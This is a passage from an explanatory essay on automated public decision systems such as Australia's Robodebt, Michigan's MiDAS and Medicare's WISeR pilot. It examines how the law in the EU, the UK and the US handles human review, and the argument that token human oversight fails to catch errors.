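Such cases were not rare. Students also often have uneven incomes, partly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) reports that the department already held data showing that many claimants' earnings fluctuated.

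A mismatch between the two records was a good reason to ask for payslips. Before Robodebt, staff investigated these mismatches, and the scheme was little more than the old process without the staff. The number of debts rose from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the royal commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the scheme's main online phase. Recipients had to prove that they did not owe the money. Carney writes that the scheme raised a total of 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people.

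### Two hundred rulings without effect

Few people managed to appeal. A 2017 ombudsman's report, cited by the Australian Academy of the Humanities, found that debt letters did not include a helpline number. Recipients had to go through two internal reviews before they could reach the independent tribunal, and the department often avoided making the formal decision that an appeal required. Carney calculates that about 400 debts, or one in 2,000, reached the tribunal.

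The tribunal ruled against Robodebt about 210 times, and the government never appealed. First-level hearings were private, whereas an appeal would have produced a public ruling that could have ended the whole scheme. The royal commission concluded that the government had avoided appeals for this reason. The department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in the rulings and went on averaging, according to the commission's report, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that the official in charge of internal reviews admitted she had never read a key ruling from 2017.

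Each successful appeal therefore cancelled one person's debt while the system kept producing thousands more. People reviewed decisions at the end of the process, but their findings were not used to correct the system. The debts were not established as unlawful until a court case in 2019.

Australia has since fixed some of these problems. The tribunal's successor can publish important rulings and refer recurring problems to the responsible department, which has three months to report what it has done. Carney thinks the reforms are better at protecting individuals than at preventing another faulty system. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the privacy law must disclose that they use computer programs for significant decisions, but they need not disclose how the programs work. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had also recommended making the rules and algorithms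 available to independent experts.

### Fraud by questionnaire

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find and punish fraud automatically from October 2013 to August 2015. When records disagreed, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, decided the case with a logic tree and started collecting money from the claimant, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Not returning the questionnaire or giving certain answers led to a finding of fraud, according to a later ruling, available on FindLaw.

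One rule counted it as fraud whenever a person had earned wages in a quarter but reported no income for some week of it, according to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). That would include someone who worked for the first six weeks of a quarter, lost the job, and truthfully reported no income afterward. Northern Express describes a part-time worker named Martin whose employer paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payslip as her weekly income, but her employer reported the actual pay for each week. It took her a year and a half to clear her name.

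Kohl writes in *Automated Stategraft* that the agency had laid off many of its staff when it introduced the system. In most cases nobody investigated whether the claimant had meant to deceive, although fraud depends on intent. The penalty was four times the benefits received, in addition to repayment.

The most often quoted error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from a review of about 22,000 cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) describes these as "some of those cases", and Justia attributes the review to the state's Auditor General. Kohl applies the rate to all of the more than 60,000 findings, but the agency's final review gives a lower figure. That review, reported in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covers 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed.

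| Who made the original finding | Findings | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these imply that about 70% of the findings were wrong. In most reversals, the agency still decided that it had overpaid the claimant, but found no intent to defraud.

Appeals revealed the problem. The Auditor General's February 2016 audit found that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings they reviewed, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Some of the other 92% went back to the agency or ended without a ruling, so 92% is not quite an error rate. But only 4,955 of almost 68,000 cases, about 7%, were resolved on appeal. MiDAS sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer used, and the agency mailed decisions to old addresses. After 30 days a finding became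 final, even if the claimant had never seen it. Those who appealed in time faced a backlog that peaked at more than 26,000 cases.

The agency's head of policy testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The agency switched off the automatic findings in August 2015, after staff warned that there were too many. The next month, the US Department of Labor told the agency that such a decision "may not be made by an automated system". According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), trained staff now decide every fraud case and contact the claimant or employer if they need more information.

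### When the law requires a person

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and protects the person's interests. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

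An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice limited this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise the lender would be unable to explain the score, and the agency, which could explain it, would have no duty to. The ruling does not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, but according to the German court, a low score led to a refusal in almost every case.

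The United Kingdom loosened its limits on automated decisions on 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell people about them and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so a token signature should not count as involvement.

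Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Makers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override their output and stop them. Under Article 26, the organisations using them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems.

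Article 22 and the UK Act would have given Robodebt's victims a clearer right to human intervention. But both rely heavily on people requesting it after a decision, and Robodebt shows how few may ask. A law that authorises automation can set stronger safeguards, such as a check before any money is taken. The AI Act comes closer to requiring a person in the loop, but a system can satisfy Article 14 if someone is able to intervene, even if no one examines each case.

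### Authority, information, time and competence

European data protection regulators advised in 2018 that real review needs someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Reviewers also need enough time to do this.

Authority is the easiest of these to check. The New Daily (2026) reports that in Australia's aged care system, a person assesses each applicant and enters the answers, but a program calculates the level of support and the assessor cannot override it. The staff who dealt with Maria's Child Benefit similarly lacked authority.

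A reviewer with authority still needs information that the machine lacked. Payslips would have shown what the fruit picker earned in July, which the yearly tax figure did not reveal. In MiDAS cases, a reviewer had to know why the wage records differed, and an employer could often have explained this in one phone call.

How much time and competence reviewers need depends on the case, as HMRC's payroll check showed. An office can test whether reviewers have enough of both by comparing how often they change decisions with how often they should. In the claims office, the machine is wrong on about 125 of the 875 flagged claims. If reviewers changed only ten decisions a month, they would be missing at least 115 errors, even if they had formal authority to correct them.

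### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that call for such oversight. Some prohibit decisions made without human involvement, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and some require the human involvement to be meaningful.

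Green argues all three depend on abilities people mostly lack. Experiments on automation bias and related problems suggest that reviewers cannot reliably tell good advice from bad, and that explanations and training do not solve this. The requirement may then do harm by making a faulty system look safe. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by saying an official makes the final decision, and the vendor can blame the official when something goes wrong. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a secret commercial risk score when sentencing defendants, provided the score came with written warnings and did not determine the sentence.

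His alternative puts the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision at all, and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the proposal, and a democratically accountable body would have to approve it.

Robodebt would have struggled to pass the first test. Before sending any letters, the department could have applied income averaging to a few hundred old cases with payslips and counted the false debts. Reviewers could not have corrected 20,000 letters a week after they were sent.

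Michigan's figures are partial evidence against Green's argument. The agency later reversed 85% of the findings the computer made alone, but only 44% of those that had also gone to an investigator. Investigators may have received stronger cases, so the difference does not measure how much they helped. The 44% error rate still supports Green's point that adding a person does not fix a bad design.

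Another objection is that institutions also fail. The royal commission found that Australia's ombudsman had left doubts about Robodebt's legality out of its reports, in a culture that Carney describes as "keeping in with government". A minister who wants the savings may approve a weak proposal, and a public consultation may attract few people who understand it. Testing in advance also cannot supply the facts of an individual case, such as Maria's flight home through Dublin. But Green does not propose abolishing human review. His strongest point is that an agency should have to show that its reviewers catch errors, which it could do with the planted test cases described earlier.

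### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. The phrase refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest person protects the system's reputation, and often its maker's.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. The autopilot switched off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots responded wrongly. Public accounts focused on their mistakes. Elish stresses that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, much as Bainbridge had warned.

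The person overseeing an automated system can also deserve some of the blame when it fails. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but prosecutors had decided years earlier not to charge Uber. Federal investigators faulted both her inattention and Uber's poor safety practices. Uber had assigned her alone to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours.

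A fairer way to assign blame is to ask what the person could have prevented. Claimants in Michigan sued several defendants, including the manager who had led the unit that collected overpayments. She testified that she had no power to stop collection, and her unit did not decide who had committed fraud. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan dismissed the claims against her and two other managers because the evidence did not show that they had approved or knowingly accepted the unlawful policies. A caseworker who signs a hundred computer-generated refusals a day could be in a worse position, because the signature makes the decision look like the caseworker's own.

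### Letting machines approve but not refuse

Some systems let a machine approve an application but allow only a person to refuse one. A California law in force since 2025 applies a version of this rule to health insurers by allowing only a licensed professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) applies the rule to a proposed system for dividing humanitarian aid. The system may prepare a queue for human review, but it "may not reject anyone on its own."

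The rule protects people from the error that usually hurts them most and speeds up approvals, but it also requires staff to review many correct refusals. Suppose the claims office's machine approves 8,000 claims and refuses 2,000, and 145 of its 245 errors are wrong refusals. Under the rule, the office reviews all 2,000 refusals, including 1,855 that are correct.

| What reviewers do | Wrong refusals | Wrong approvals |
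|---|---|---|
| No review | 145 | 100 |
| Decide afresh and get 5% wrong | 7 | 193 |
| Accept 60% of wrong refusals and overturn no right ones | 87 | 100 |
| Sign everything | 145 | 100 |

At the costs used earlier (100 for a wrong refusal, 20 for a wrong approval and 4 for a review), the 2,000 reviews cost 8,000. If reviewers never overturn a correct refusal, they have to catch at least 55% of the wrong ones for the reviews to be worth their cost. If the office pays by the case, signing off on every refusal without checking it costs as much as careful review but corrects no wrong refusals.

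The rule creates so much work that it encourages reviewers to sign quickly. If the claims office spent the same 240 hours a month on refusals that it spent on flagged claims, it would have about seven minutes for each refusal, but an edge case takes half an hour. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had signed more than 300,000 refusals over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, one person could sign a month of the claims office's refusals in 40 minutes. Cigna replied that the process only checked the billing codes for common, low-cost procedures.

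Wrong approvals can also hurt people. MiDAS approved and paid some benefits, then issued fraud findings against the same claimants. An agency that lets a machine approve claims should limit its own power to demand the money back from people who told the truth. It should also treat suspensions, reductions and repayment demands as refusals, because otherwise the machine can still take money away.

The rule protects people less when the budget is fixed. A household at the bottom of an aid queue gets nothing, even though nobody has refused it. Nowak notes that a programme in Togo, which ranked households using mobile-phone data, missed 53% of those it was meant to reach. A reviewer who sees only the selected households cannot correct these omissions, so someone also has to check a sample of the households that were not selected.

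### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, has usually paid for treatment without requiring approval first. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help review approval requests for selected treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or misuse, such as skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. Providers can skip the request, but then face a review before Medicare pays.

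Software can help approve a request, but CMS requires a licensed clinician to decide whether a request should be refused for not meeting Medicare's rules. The authority to refuse therefore rests with someone who is, on paper, competent to make that decision. Providers can send more documents as often as they like, which helps when information is missing. They can also ask to discuss a refusal with a clinician.

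CMS pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews prevent, which works against the safeguard. If the share were 15%, a company would earn $1,500 for stopping a $10,000 procedure and nothing for approving it. Hospitals and members of Congress objected to this incentive before the pilot began. CMS adjusts the payments for the quality of the company's work and can audit its decisions, which should help if the audits cover enough refusals.

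This process also resembles Robodebt. A refusal before treatment is not a formal payment decision, so the patient cannot appeal it. The provider has to treat the patient, submit a claim and have Medicare deny it before the appeals process opens. If the doctor will not take that financial risk, the patient may never be able to appeal, and CMS would count no appeal.

Low appeal numbers will therefore be weak evidence that the refusals are right. CMS could learn more by having clinicians with no financial stake in the result review a random sample of refused cases without seeing the first decision. It could also publish how long each company's clinicians spend on a refusal and how often they disagree with the software. If a company's clinicians almost never disagree with the software but the independent clinicians often do, the software is in effect refusing treatment on its own.
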